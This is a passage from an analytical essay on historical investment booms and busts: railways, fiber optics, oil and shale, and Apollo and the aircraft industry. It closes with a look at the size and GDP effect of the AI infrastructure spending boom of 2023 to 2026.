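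Odlyzko finds that the new lines cost about 50% more than planned and brought in 30 to 40% less revenue. Running costs took half of that revenue instead of the expected 40%. The official projected return was about 7%. Suppose a line was expected to cost £100 and bring in £11.67 a year in revenue, leaving a profit of £7. If revenue is 35% lower and half of it goes on running costs, the profit is £3.79. The line has cost £150 to build, so the return is only 2.5%. British government bonds paid about 3% with far less risk.

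Building continued through the slump because shareholders still owed installments on their shares and companies preferred finishing a line to abandoning it. The network grew by about 840 miles a year from 1845 to 1850 and by about 330 a year over the next five years. Another boom in the 1860s then added about as much mileage as the one in the 1840s, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022). The bust therefore slowed the spread of railways but didn't stop it. It may also have slowed improvements to engines or signals, which mileage doesn't measure.

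### Whether British investors were irrational

Odlyzko thinks investors suffered a "collective hallucination", because public information showed that the lines couldn't pay. Specialists called traffic takers estimated a line's revenue from the existing traffic on nearby roads and canals. Their forecasts were very accurate in the 1830s. In the 1840s they projected lower profits than before, but investors dismissed the forecasts as too cautious and hoped for returns of 10%.

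The total revenue that investors needed was even less plausible. Odlyzko infers from the size of the planned network and the profits people hoped for that railway revenue had to rise from £6 million in 1845 to about £60 million by the early 1850s, which would have been more than 10% of GDP. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. The science writer Dionysius Lardner published figures in October 1846 that showed the problem, but investors ignored them. The £60 million is Odlyzko's reconstruction, however, and few people at the time added up the whole industry's revenue.

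Campbell considers the same investors short-sighted but rational. He compared established railways with 22 large companies in other industries for each of 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. Railway shares were expensive relative to their current dividends in 80 of those weeks. Once he allowed for how much dividends grew over the next few years, the apparent overpricing disappeared. Investors had foreseen the short-term growth in dividends but not what would happen when all the new lines opened.

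Campbell's test covers established lines that paid dividends, but much of the money went into new ones. It also sets a lower standard than Odlyzko's, because it checks whether investors priced railways consistently with their own expectations, not whether those expectations made sense, which is Odlyzko's question. Campbell and Odlyzko could both be right, and on either account investors gave too little thought to how much track their rivals were building, much like the shipowners in Greenwood and Hanson's study.

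Inexperience doesn't explain the investors' mistake. Campbell and Turner found that women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, provided only 1.2% of the capital in Parliament's lists of railway subscribers. Merchants provided 30.7%, and the top 4% of subscribers provided half. Many subscribers may have sold early, though, so the lists don't show who owned the shares when prices collapsed.

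Another historian, R. A. Bryer, called the boom a swindle of provincial investors by wealthy Londoners. *The railway mania of 1845‐1847* (2003) examines this theory. Campbell and Turner's data count against it, because railway insiders invested a lot of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors.

Investors were also right about how large railways would become. Britain's network peaked at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s, within the range that enthusiasts in the 1840s had expected by about 1850. The growth took about 70 years longer than they expected, which was far too long for investors who had borrowed to buy shares.

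### The American boom and the crash of 1873

The American railroad network doubled from 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1872, according to Ahamed's *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026). The World Bank's *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026) says companies built 33,000 miles between 1868 and 1871. Both figures can be right only if companies built almost nothing in the rest of the period from 1865 to 1872, so the World Bank's dates are probably too narrow.

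American railroad construction averaged about 2.5% of GDP through the 1870s and 1880s, and peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, or nearly 5%. Britain's share was larger in 1847, but the American financing was more fragile. More than three-quarters of the money came from bonds, and a company can go bankrupt if it misses an interest payment, though it can cut its dividend without defaulting.

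Many railroad lines duplicated one another or ran through thinly populated areas. By Ahamed's count, only about 100 of the country's 350 railroad companies paid a dividend in the fall of 1872. European investors, who had bought many of the railroads' bonds, had also become more cautious after the Franco-Prussian War began in 1870.

The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. By early 1873 he had raised $14 million, and workers had laid less than a third of the track. Cooke began lending the railroad his depositors' money, which they could withdraw at any time. His bank closed on September 18, 1873, and the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years a third of American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) similarly describes railroads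 failing once they had more bonds to sell than investors wanted.

The crash stopped construction of new lines, and Ahamed estimates that it set the network back by half a decade. Financing probably explains the difference from Britain. British companies could call on shareholders who had already promised to pay, while American companies had to find new buyers for their bonds.

A lack of money limited American railroad construction, both when the boom ended and during the slump. Engineers already knew how to build railroads, and construction revived when investors returned. Further booms around 1881 and 1893 also ended in busts.

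### The fiber boom

Optical fiber is a thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies rushed to lay it between major cities. Their annual capital expenditure rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002, according to figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). The industry had about $1 trillion of debt when it crashed, according to the World Bank.

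Companies justified this construction by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it about 2,000-fold in three years. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but afterwards it only doubled each year, or grew eightfold in three years. Dreazen traced the claim to UUNet, a subsidiary of WorldCom, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal article. People familiar with UUNet told him that it had counted the capacity of its cables as traffic, so adding capacity raised the traffic figures used to justify adding more.

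New ideas added to the excess of fiber capacity. Engineers had learned to send many wavelengths of light through one fiber, each carrying its own data, so a fully equipped fiber could carry 800 gigabits a second. Odlyzko estimated in Laser Focus World that the total traffic on America's main internet routes averaged about 300 gigabits a second in late 2002. No single fiber could serve every city, but companies needed far fewer new cables than they would have with older equipment.

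The price of long-distance capacity fell by an average of 65% a year for two years, so a connection that had cost $100 now cost about $12. WorldCom and dozens of other companies went bankrupt.

After the crash, few homes had fast local connections, and there was little online video to fill the long-distance cables. American internet traffic still grew 85% in 2002. International capacity requirements then rose more than 22-fold over seven years, or about 56% a year, according to TeleGeography data reported by Cablefax. Companies met this demand largely by adding wavelengths to existing fibers. They laid comparatively little new fiber for most of the decade, but in 2011 American installation was the highest since 2000, as Communications of the ACM reported.

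The bust therefore did little to slow internet use, but it reduced demand for some of the technology behind the network. Laser Focus World noted that techniques for sending more data through each fiber, which companies had promoted heavily during the boom, were finding few buyers. Networks had so much spare capacity that they did not need these techniques yet.

### Where the 2.7% figure comes from

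Writers often say that only 2.7% of America's fiber was in use after the crash. The World Bank repeated the figure in 2026, citing Dreazen, who credited the research firm TeleGeography. TeleGeography's *Metro fiber glut smaller than oversupply in long-haul transport* (August 2002) reported that business internet connections in the top American markets amounted to less than 3% of the capacity of *lit* long-distance fiber, meaning fiber with working equipment attached. If this was Dreazen's source, his article presented a comparison of demand with working capacity as the share of all fiber in the ground that was in use.

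Estimates of fiber use vary widely because they measure different things. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) reports estimates by the investment bank Merrill Lynch, and *TIA calls for more U.S. optical capacity* (Lightwave, 2002) gives figures from an industry association.

| What the estimate measures | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| City fiber that was lit, end of 2001 | 45–75% | Lightwave |
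| All carriers' fiber that was lit, 2001 | 35% | Hardy |
| Long-distance fiber that was lit, 2002 | 25% | Lightwave |
| Average use of working capacity, 2002 | 10.7% | Hardy |
| Business internet connections relative to lit long-distance capacity, 2002 | Under 3% | TeleGeography |
| Lit share of the capacity possible with every fiber fully equipped | About 1% | Laser Focus World |

Even the 10.7% was less bad than it looks. Average use had historically been about 15%, because networks need spare capacity for busy periods and for backup when a cable fails. Unlit fiber also adds little to the cost of a network, since digging the trench costs far more than the glass, so a sensible company lays many spare strands while the ground is open.

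The collapse in prices shows that there was still excess capacity. But none of these figures supports the implication of "2.7% in use" that companies built 37 times as much as they needed. Marciniak notes that the economist Christiaan Hogendorn separated cables that companies owned from capacity they had leased or swapped with one another, and also found less overbuilding than the headlines suggested.

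### Perez, and Hobart and Huber

Carlota Perez argued in a 2002 book that major technologies spread in two periods with a crash between them. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* explains her theory. In the *installation* period, speculators pay for infrastructure that may not be a sensible investment, and the crash then ruins many of them. In the *deployment* period, other businesses build on that infrastructure.

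In this theory, the losses are useful because they make the infrastructure cheap. Suppose a cable cost $100 million and its owner must earn $10 million a year to satisfy lenders. If the owner goes bankrupt and a buyer gets the cable for $10 million, the buyer needs to earn only $1 million a year and can charge customers much less. Something similar happened with fiber. The investor and writer Byrne Hobart told McKenzie in *Boom, busts, and long term progress with Byrne Hobart* that Google bought some for a small fraction of its original cost.

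Railways fit Perez's pattern less well. Britain had railway booms in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s, and America had three between 1869 and 1896, so it is hard to say which crash ended the installation period. Her periods also don't correspond to separate phases of construction and invention, since companies were laying fiber and inventing better ways to use it at the same time.

Hobart and Tobias Huber add in their book *Boom* that bubbles are "coordinating mechanisms". An investment that makes little sense alone may pay off if others invest in related things, and a bubble leads investors to start at the same time. For instance, internet providers made online shops more worthwhile, and the shops gave people a reason to pay for internet access. This resembles the model by Evans, Honkapohja and Romer, in which investors' shared optimism produces the growth they expect.

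If Hobart and Huber are right, a boom increases ideas and construction together, which is evidence against the claim that the two alternate. Stratechery gives the example of a feature that Microsoft added to its web browser in 1999, while competing with Netscape. The feature let a page fetch new data without reloading, and many later web applications relied on it.

Investment during the fiber boom was badly coordinated. About 40 companies ran internet networks between cities, often along the same routes, while most homes still had slow connections. A shared vision should have encouraged related investment, such as faster local connections to those homes.

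Hobart and Huber distinguish bubbles about a radically different future from those about more of the same, such as the American housing bubble of the 2000s. They expect lasting benefits mainly from the first kind. Britain's railway boom of the 1840s is hard to classify because railways were revolutionary but already established by 1845, and investors mostly wanted more of what had recently paid well.

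### Hindsight and wasted capital

People who defend bubbles usually cite technologies that succeeded. Railways and the internet became essential, so the money lost on them seems worthwhile. Canals are a weaker example because railways made many of them redundant, according to EconoFact. A fair test would list every large investment boom, whether or not its technology succeeded, then count how many left something useful.

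Hindsight can also make booms look worse than they were, since people remember the crashes. Odlyzko (2010) points out in *This time is different* that Britain's railway boom of the 1830s was wildly speculative but made money for its investors. Share prices fell in that boom too, but recovered once the lines opened. This experience encouraged investors in the 1840s to hold on to their shares and ignore the warnings.

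Useful infrastructure can still be a poor use of money. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) reports that Odlyzko and the economic historians William Quinn and John Turner were "less sanguine" about the railway boom's benefits. Part of what investors lose goes to someone else, as when Google bought fiber for less than it had cost to lay. But building a second railway between two towns that need only one uses up labor and iron that could have built something else.

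Building too early is also expensive. If a company spends $100 million on a cable ten years before anyone needs it, and the money could have earned 7% a year elsewhere, the cable has effectively cost $197 million by the time it is useful. Shorter-lived equipment may wear out before anyone needs it, which is why Stratechery expects AI chips to leave behind less usable infrastructure than fiber did.

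How much of this waste was avoidable depends on the alternative. Odlyzko (2016) agrees that competition gave Britain an inefficient railway network, but thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced a worse one, because most experts misunderstood what railways would do for the economy. Slower private investment was another alternative, but nobody knows how much of the network it would have built. The lines that opened in the 1850s and 1860s suggest that Britain would eventually have had a large network even without the boom of the 1840s.

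## Oil and aerospace

Oil companies decide how much to drill mainly based on prices. Governments and a limited number of airlines place most of the large orders in aerospace. Both industries have gone from rapid hiring to mass layoffs several times since the 1960s, losing experienced people each time. Oil is also a good test of the alternation claim, because a new combination of methods ended a decline in American output that had seemed geologically inevitable.

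### From the oil shocks to the crash of 1986

Arab producers cut their oil exports in October 1973, and the price of oil imported into the United States tripled within a year. The Iranian revolution and the war between Iran and Iraq then more than doubled that price between 1978 and 1980. The price American producers received rose even more, because between 1979 and 1981 the government removed the federal price controls that had kept domestic oil cheap.

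The table shows how drilling and output responded. Its figures come from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office. The prices are from *Crude Oil Refiner Acquisition Costs, 1968-2011* (2012) and the output is from *World Crude Oil Production* (2004). The counts of working rigs are from *Crude Oil and Natural Gas Rotary Rigs in Operation, Selected Years, 1949-2011* and the wells are from *Crude Oil and Natural Gas Exploratory and Development Wells, Selected Years, 1949-2010*. OPEC is a group of oil-exporting countries that tries to influence the price by limiting production.

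| Year | Imported oil, per barrel | US drilling rigs | US wells drilled | US output, million barrels a day | Non-OPEC output, including US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $13.93 | 1,660 | 38,721 | 8.4 | 26.1 |
| 1978 | $14.57 | 2,259 | 50,145 | 8.7 | 30.7 |
| 1981 | $37.05 | 3,970 | 92,090 | 8.6 | 33.6 |
| 1983 | $29.30 | 2,232 | 76,405 | 8.7 | 35.8 |
| 1985 | $26.99 | 1,980 | 70,796 | 9.0 | 37.8 |
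| 1986 | $14.00 | 964 | 40,611 | 8.7 | 38.0 |
| 1988 | $14.56 | 936 | 32,343 | 8.1 | 38.4 |

American companies drilled 2.4 times as many wells in 1981 as in 1975, but output rose by only 2%, even though Alaska's huge Prudhoe Bay field had started producing in between. Output from older fields was falling, and companies had already drilled the best sites. The extra investment raised output so little that capital was clearly not the binding constraint on American oil in those years.

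Investment increased oil production much more effectively abroad, but slowly. Britain produced 12,000 barrels a day in 1975, 1.6 million in 1979 and 2.5 million in 1985. Although companies had found several of the largest North Sea fields before the 1973 shock, they still needed years to build the platforms and pipelines. Britain, Norway and Mexico together supplied more than 40% of the growth in non-OPEC output between 1973 and 1985.

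By the time this oil arrived, customers were using less. Drivers bought more efficient cars, power stations switched to other fuels, and a recession reduced demand further. World oil output fell 15% between 1979 and 1983.

In the cobweb model, the price would have collapsed at that point. Instead, Saudi Arabia cut its own production from 9.9 million barrels a day in 1980 to 3.4 million in 1985, according to EIA's *World Crude Oil Production* (2012). The cartel thereby kept the price near $27 and postponed the crash, but the excess grew because companies elsewhere kept drilling.

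Saudi Arabia then gave up defending the price and tried to win back its customers. World Oil's *Boom to bust the fight for an import fee* explains that Saudi Arabia began charging refiners according to what their gasoline and other products sold for, which guaranteed them a profit on every barrel. Other OPEC countries did the same. The average price of OPEC crude fell from $23.29 in December 1985 to $9.85 in July 1986.

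Drilling had started to fall well before the crash of 1986. Between 1981 and 1983 the number of American rigs dropped 44%, although the oil price fell only 21%. Many of the wells planned in 1981 made sense only if prices kept rising, so even a small decline stopped them. The crash then halved the number of rigs, and the industry laid off hundreds of thousands of workers, according to the American Association of Petroleum Geologists' *Crash of 86 left permanent scars* (2006).

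Non-OPEC output nevertheless kept rising until 1988, and Norway's nearly doubled between 1986 and 1990. Once a company has paid for an offshore platform, it will keep pumping at any price that covers its running costs. Saudi Arabia also had a lot of idle capacity it could restart without building anything.

The slump therefore lasted a long time. In March 1986, an Oklahoma drilling contractor said there would be another boom "sooner or later", according to the industry magazine E&P. He was right, but the average price of imported oil didn't return to its 1985 level until 2000, or until 2005 after adjusting for inflation.

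### How shale became worth drilling

American crude output peaked at 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970, according to EIA's *Petroleum Overview, Selected Years, 1949-2003*, and had fallen to 5.7 million by 2003. Geologists had long known that shale, a fine-grained rock, contains a lot of oil and gas, but its pores connect so poorly that very little of it flows into an ordinary well.

Two techniques together solved this problem. In *hydraulic fracturing*, a crew pumps fluid into a well at high pressure to crack the rock, and sand in the fluid holds the cracks open. In *horizontal drilling*, the well turns sideways and runs along the layer of rock. A well that runs sideways through shale for 1,500 meters touches 15 times as much rock as a vertical well through a layer 100 meters thick. The crew can also fracture the rock in many places along the horizontal well. Both techniques were already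 in use, and horizontal drilling had become profitable in oil wells by the late 1980s.

*A Retrospective Review of Shale Gas Development in the United States* (Wang and Krupnick, 2013) traces the breakthrough to Mitchell Energy, a gas company that drilled its first well in the Barnett Shale of Texas in 1981. By 1997 it had spent about $250 million there and hadn't earned the money back. Mitchell could afford this because a pipeline company was paying it well above the market price for gas. Mitchell also needed new gas to keep its processing plant running. When prices crashed in 1986, its managers cut spending on the Barnett to a minimum.

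The solution came from an attempt to save money. Mitchell's engineers had been thickening their water with gel so that it could carry more sand, as nearly everyone in the industry thought necessary. In 1996 they fractured a well with far less gel than the usual standards required, and the results were very good. The next year they tried "slick water", a mixture of mostly water and a little sand that another company, UPR, was using in a different kind of rock. Slick water cut the cost of fracturing by about half and the cost of the whole well by nearly a quarter, and the wells later produced more gas. Thin fluid can get into smaller cracks than gel can, and it leaves less residue to block them.

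Mitchell tried only four horizontal wells and did not think the results justified drilling more. Devon Energy bought the company for $3.5 billion in January 2002 and combined slick water with horizontal drilling and better ways of mapping the fractures. In 2008, companies completed 2,901 horizontal wells in the Barnett and 183 vertical ones, according to World Oil's *Shale plays revolutionize U.S. production*. Shale's share of American gas production rose from 1.6% in 2000 to 23.1% in 2010. Meanwhile, drillers in North Dakota adapted the same methods to oil.

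Wang and Krupnick consider technology the most important cause of the boom, though they don't try to measure its share. High gas prices in the 2000s and American property law also helped. Because landowners could lease out the rights to the gas under their land, Mitchell could lease large areas cheaply and profit from its discovery by selling the company.

People disagree about how much credit the government deserves. The Breakthrough Institute's *New Investigation Finds Decades of Government Funding Behind Shale Revolution* quotes Dan Steward, a former Mitchell geologist, who credits the Department of Energy with starting the work. Wang and Krupnick rely heavily on Steward's history of the Barnett but give the department a smaller role. Its $137 million shale program covered other regions, and tax credits made little difference to Mitchell. But the program's success elsewhere probably encouraged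 Mitchell to try, and public money was essential for developing a way to map fractures by detecting tiny earthquakes.

Mitchell found the method between 1996 and 1999, when prices were low and few rigs were working. Large amounts of capital arrived only after it worked, so an idea ended this shortage. But finding the idea took 16 years of drilling at a loss, which supports the view that testing ideas can be harder than having them.

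### Cheap money and the price fall of 2014

Shale drillers soon produced too much gas. As gas prices fell, they moved their rigs to oil, which still sold for about $100 a barrel. The number of gas rigs dropped from 1,491 in 2008 to 333 in 2014, while oil rigs rose from 379 to 1,527, according to the EIA's *Crude Oil and Natural Gas Drilling Activity Measurements* (2016).

Investors paid for much of this. Interest rates were very low after the 2008 financial crisis, and lenders were looking for better returns. The EIA found that in 2012 and early 2013, onshore oil producers' cash from operations covered only about half of their capital expenditure. They had to raise the rest by borrowing, issuing shares or selling property.

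Shale companies also had to keep spending just to maintain output, because a new well loses much of its output in the first year. A company that produces 100 barrels a day from wells declining by 40% a year has to add 40 barrels a day within the year to hold production steady, and 60 to grow by 20%.

Oil prices began to fall in mid-2014, and American crude was 47% cheaper in the first half of 2015 than a year earlier, according to PI Process Instrumentation's *As Oil Prices Fall, U.S. Onshore Oil Producers Face Financial Strain* (2015). Saudi Arabia again chose to protect its market share instead of the price. The number of American oil rigs fell 80% in 19 months, from 1,596 in October 2014 to 320 in May 2016. A similar fall in the 1980s took five years.

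Output reacted later, rising to about 9.6 million barrels a day in mid-2015 before it started to fall, according to The National's *US onshore oil producers suffer heavy losses*. Some companies had already sold their oil in advance at higher prices, and many needed cash to repay lenders. The EIA found that debt repayments took 83% of the operating cash of 44 companies in the year to June 2015, William Watts of MarketWatch reported.

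Each remaining rig also produced much more oil. Companies drilled longer horizontal wells and used more sand, but part of the gain came from choosing better sites. If half of a company's rigs drill wells that produce 600 barrels a day and the other half drill wells that produce 300, the average is 450. If the company stops drilling the poorer wells, the average rises to 600, a gain of a third without any new method.

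The earlier boom and bust show a similar effect. EIA's figures imply that the average working rig drilled about 135,000 feet in 1970, 105,000 in the boom year of 1981 and 174,000 in 1987. Companies probably used slower rigs and less experienced crews during the boom, then dropped them first in the bust.

But better methods must explain much of the gain that lasted. By October 2025 only 397 oil rigs were working, about a quarter of the 2014 number, according to EIA's *U.S. rig counts remain low as production efficiencies improve* (2025). Yet the United States was producing more than 13 million barrels a day, far above its old peak.

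Investors did less well than the industry's engineers. The consulting firm Deloitte calculated in 2020 that, over a decade, shale companies had spent $300 billion more than they took in. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, also cites Deloitte's figures of $450 billion in write-downs and nearly 200 bankruptcies. The $300 billion and $450 billion overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the losses. CNN (2020) notes that the same cheap capital had paid for the innovations that made drilling more efficient.

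### What shorter lead times changed

An offshore field can take a decade to develop, but a company can often drill and fracture a shale well within a few months. A shale well's output also falls quickly, so excess capacity soon disappears if companies stop drilling. The number of American rigs rose by more than 40% between May and November 2016. After the crash of 1986, by contrast, the yearly average stayed below 1,200 rigs until 2005.

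Short lead times also make it easier to manage risk. A shale producer can sell the next year or two of output in advance at a fixed price, and a new well produces a large part of its lifetime output in that time. The owner of an offshore platform can't fix the price of the next 20 years of output this way.

Companies still invested too much. When prices rose, hundreds of them could expand at once, and the new oil pushed prices down again before they had repaid their debts. Each company could quickly correct its mistake or repeat it. Shorter lead times therefore shortened the slump more than they reduced the losses.

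### Apollo and the layoffs in Seattle

In 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing people on the Moon by the end of the decade. NASA grew from 10,000 employees in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966. Its contractors' workforce grew tenfold in five years, from 36,500 to 376,700, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*.

NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget in 1964 and 1965, according to The Space Report's *Space Data Insights*. Its spending peaked at $5.9 billion, or 4.41% of the budget, according to lovemoney's *What NASA really costs the US government and how that has changed* (2022). A history of the agency on Fandom dates that peak to 1966. The dates probably differ because Congress grants money before NASA spends it.

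NASA's budget peaked in 1966, about three years before the first Moon landing in July 1969. By then contractors had finished most of the expensive development work, and Congress had little interest in funding another project that size. The budget had fallen to about $3 billion by 1974, according to Statista. Consumer prices had risen by about half since 1966, so NASA could buy only about a third as much as it could that year.

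This bust could happen without anyone misjudging a market because one customer had wanted a particular result by a particular date and needed far fewer people after getting it. Contractors employed nearly everyone who worked on Apollo, so NASA could shrink the program by letting contracts end.

Other customers cut back at the same time. The government was spending less on the Vietnam War, and airlines had ordered more planes than they needed. Employment in American aerospace fell from about 1.5 million in 1968 to less than a million in the early 1970s.

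Boeing, which built airliners and the first stage of the Saturn V moon rocket, was hit especially hard. Its workforce in the Seattle area fell from about 100,000 in 1967 to under 39,000 in April 1971. U.S. airlines had ordered no new planes from Boeing for more than a year, the 747 had cost far more to develop than planned, and in March 1971 Congress stopped funding the company's supersonic airliner. Seattle's unemployment rate rose to about twice the national average.

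### The order cycle for airliners

Airlines order planes when they are profitable and expect traffic to grow. They pay a deposit, make further payments during construction and wait years for delivery. If a recession comes before delivery, the new planes arrive when the airlines already have too many seats. The airlines then order few planes, and the factories slow down after finishing those already under contract. Boeing delivered 376 jets in 1968 and 97 in 1972. Its deliveries fell again from a peak of 620 in 1999 to 281 in 2003.

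A backlog of orders protects an aircraft manufacturer from a short recession. At the end of 2024, Airbus had 8,658 aircraft on order and had delivered 766 that year, so its backlog equaled about 11 years of production at that rate. When one airline postponed a delivery, Airbus could often offer the slot to another.

A long backlog can also result from production problems. The pandemic stopped most air travel in 2020, and suppliers laid off workers they later struggled to replace. When travel recovered, shortages of engines, seats and metal parts delayed deliveries. Boeing also had safety problems and a strike. Airlines waited longer partly because production had fallen, so the backlog overstated how much their demand had grown.

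The aircraft market has only two large manufacturers, and both know that a plane they deliver this year may leave them with less work later. They have less reason to rush than a shale company with hundreds of rivals. Their caution resembles that of gas turbine makers and makes shortages last longer.

### What each bust did to knowledge

Layoffs scatter people who know how to work together, and some of what they know isn't written down. Boeing ran into this problem in 1997, when it had many orders and tried to raise production quickly after several years of job cuts. New workers made mistakes, suppliers fell behind, and parts arrived in the wrong order. Boeing had to stop its 737 and 747 assembly lines for about a month, and its production problems cost $1.6 billion in one quarter.

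The Saturn V's engines are a more extreme case. When young NASA engineers studied a leftover F-1 engine in 2013, they had the original drawings. But the people who built the engines had adjusted each one by hand, and the drawings didn't record everything they did. The engineers had to take an engine apart to understand how it worked.

Other Apollo methods survived inside companies. The engine that lowered astronauts to the Moon mixed its fuel and oxidizer with a simple pintle injector. TRW, which built the engine, kept developing the injector for decades. Tom Mueller, a TRW engineer, joined SpaceX at its founding in 2002 and used a pintle injector in the Merlin engine, which powers the company's Falcon 9 rocket.

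Something similar happened in the Barnett Shale, where Mitchell kept drilling through the slump, partly to hold its equipment and staff together until conditions improved. Chevron gave up on the area in 1997, but the next year Mitchell hired a geologist who knew Chevron's data. He suspected that Mitchell had underestimated the gas in the rock, and new tests in 1999 showed that the old estimate was too low by a factor of at least 2.5. Slick-water fracturing revived an approach common in the 1950s, before the industry switched to gel.

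So a bust can also spread knowledge if someone is still hiring. Mitchell was hiring in 1998, but few employers in the early 1970s wanted people who could build moon rockets. NASA now has to recruit people with those skills again. The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* describes NASA's plan to bring in thousands of engineers from industry for its new Moon program. They will serve two-year terms, so they may take much of what they learn with them when they leave.

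### The long wait for cheaper rockets

After Apollo, NASA wanted reusable shuttles, a space station, lunar bases and a mission to Mars. It got approval only for a scaled-back Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981. NASA intended the Shuttle to make spaceflight cheap, but it didn't. Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, estimated in 2018 that launching a kilogram into low orbit cost about $18,500 on average between 1970 and 2000, with no lasting decline. The Shuttle cost about $54,500 per kilogram, and SpaceX's Falcon 9 about $2,700.

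The Falcon 9 figure is somewhat too low because it divides the price of a standard launch by the rocket's maximum payload, which it can carry only if SpaceX gives up recovering the first stage. With a realistic load, the price is closer to $4,000 per kilogram, still less than a quarter of the earlier average.

The basic idea of landing a rocket upright was old by the time SpaceX did it with the Falcon 9, so a lack of ideas doesn't explain the wait very well. In 1993, McDonnell Douglas flew the DC-X, a small test rocket that took off and landed upright. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and reused one in 2017, helped by better computers and years of engineering.

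Reuse saves money only if the rocket flies often. Suppose a reusable fleet costs $1 billion a year in staff and facilities, and each flight adds $20 million. Each flight then costs $220 million at 5 flights a year, but only $30 million at 100. The Space Shuttle averaged between 4 and 5 flights a year. Cheaper launches would have attracted more customers, but nobody wanted to pay to develop a cheaper rocket before those customers existed.

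Government aerospace contracts usually repaid a company's costs and added a fee, so the company had little reason to cut costs. In 2008, NASA instead agreed to pay SpaceX a fixed $1.6 billion for 12 cargo flights, which let SpaceX keep whatever it saved. SpaceX later created much of its own demand for launches by putting up thousands of its Starlink internet satellites. A new kind of buyer therefore mattered at least as much as a new idea or more capital.

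### How the two industries compare

| Case | Lead time | Who paid | What ended the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, 1973–1986 | Often 5 to 10 years | Oil companies and lenders | Capital, and lower demand |
| Shale | Months for a well | Shareholders and lenders | An idea, then capital |
| Apollo | 8 years | Taxpayers | Government money |
| Airliners | Several years | Airlines and leasing companies | More production, or a recession |
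| Reusable rockets | More than a decade | NASA and private investors | An old idea with a new kind of buyer |

Lead time mostly determined how long an excess lasted, and the source of funding determined what could end a boom. Falling prices ended the oil booms. NASA wasn't selling anything, so Apollo depended on money from Congress, which could end the program even though the technology worked. New owners could keep using the wells left by the oil busts, but the Saturn V had no other customer, and some of the unused rockets became museum exhibits.

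Shale fits the alternation claim better than anything in aerospace. Around 1980, more capital achieved little in American oil fields. A new method appeared during the slump, and capital then became useful again. But the method depended on horizontal drilling, which oil companies had developed elsewhere for their own reasons, and a lucky gas contract kept Mitchell in business long enough to find the method. In Apollo, spending and invention rose together. Arena Magazine's *Bubbling Up* reports that Hobart and Huber count both Apollo and fracking as useful bubbles. However, only shale left an industry that could pay for its next round of improvements.

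## The AI investment boom of 2023 to 2026

By 2026, companies were spending more on AI infrastructure, relative to American GDP, than telecommunications companies had spent at the peak of the fiber boom. That year, the largest builders' spending exceeded the cash their businesses brought in, so the boom now depends on lenders and shareholders as well as on demand for AI.

### The size of the boom

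Five companies do most of the building. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects their capital expenditure from company filings. The last column of the table gives the October 2026 guidance listed in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), except for Oracle, where it gives the forecast Wachter and Wachter used in June.

| Company | 2024, $ billions | 2025, $ billions | 2026, $ billions |
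|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| **Total** | **226** | **381** | **785–805** |

The totals are approximate because companies treat leases differently and the earlier figures for Microsoft and Oracle cover financial years that end before December. The totals also include spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses. But the five companies spent only about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, so most of the increase since then is probably for AI.

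Whether this is a record depends on what people count. The next table adds estimates from Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) and Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) to the earlier railway figures.

| Investment | Share of GDP | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | 7.3% | Peak year |
| American railroads, early 1870s | Nearly 5% | Peak |
| American railroads, 1865–1890 | 2.4% | Yearly average |
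| American telecommunications, late 1990s | 1.5% | Peak |
| American telecommunications, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | Yearly average |
| AI, 2026 (Wachter and Wachter) | 2.4% | Five companies' worldwide spending, divided by US GDP |
| AI, 2026 (Furman) | 2.5% | All US spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment |
| AI, 2025–2032 (Van Nieuwerburgh) | 3.6% | Projected yearly average |

AI spending in 2026 is well above the telecommunications peak, but about half the American railroad peak and a third of the British one. Van Nieuwerburgh projects 3.6%, which would exceed the American railroad average, but he assumes that companies will complete 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032. His estimate in March was 2.8%, so the projection changes quickly.

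Furman's 2.5% includes computers that businesses would have bought anyway. Only 1.3% of GDP is above the trend of 2015 to 2022. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) counted only data centers and factories for computer equipment, which came to about 1% of US GDP in mid-2025. They concluded that the AI boom was half the size of the dot-com boom, but their dot-com figure covers all business spending on computers and software, a much broader category.

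### Why GDP has risen so little

Furman, an economist who once advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the extra spending. He found that the spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026.

Imports explain most of the gap. When an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract from GDP. Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. That leaves domestic spending of about 0.3% of GDP.

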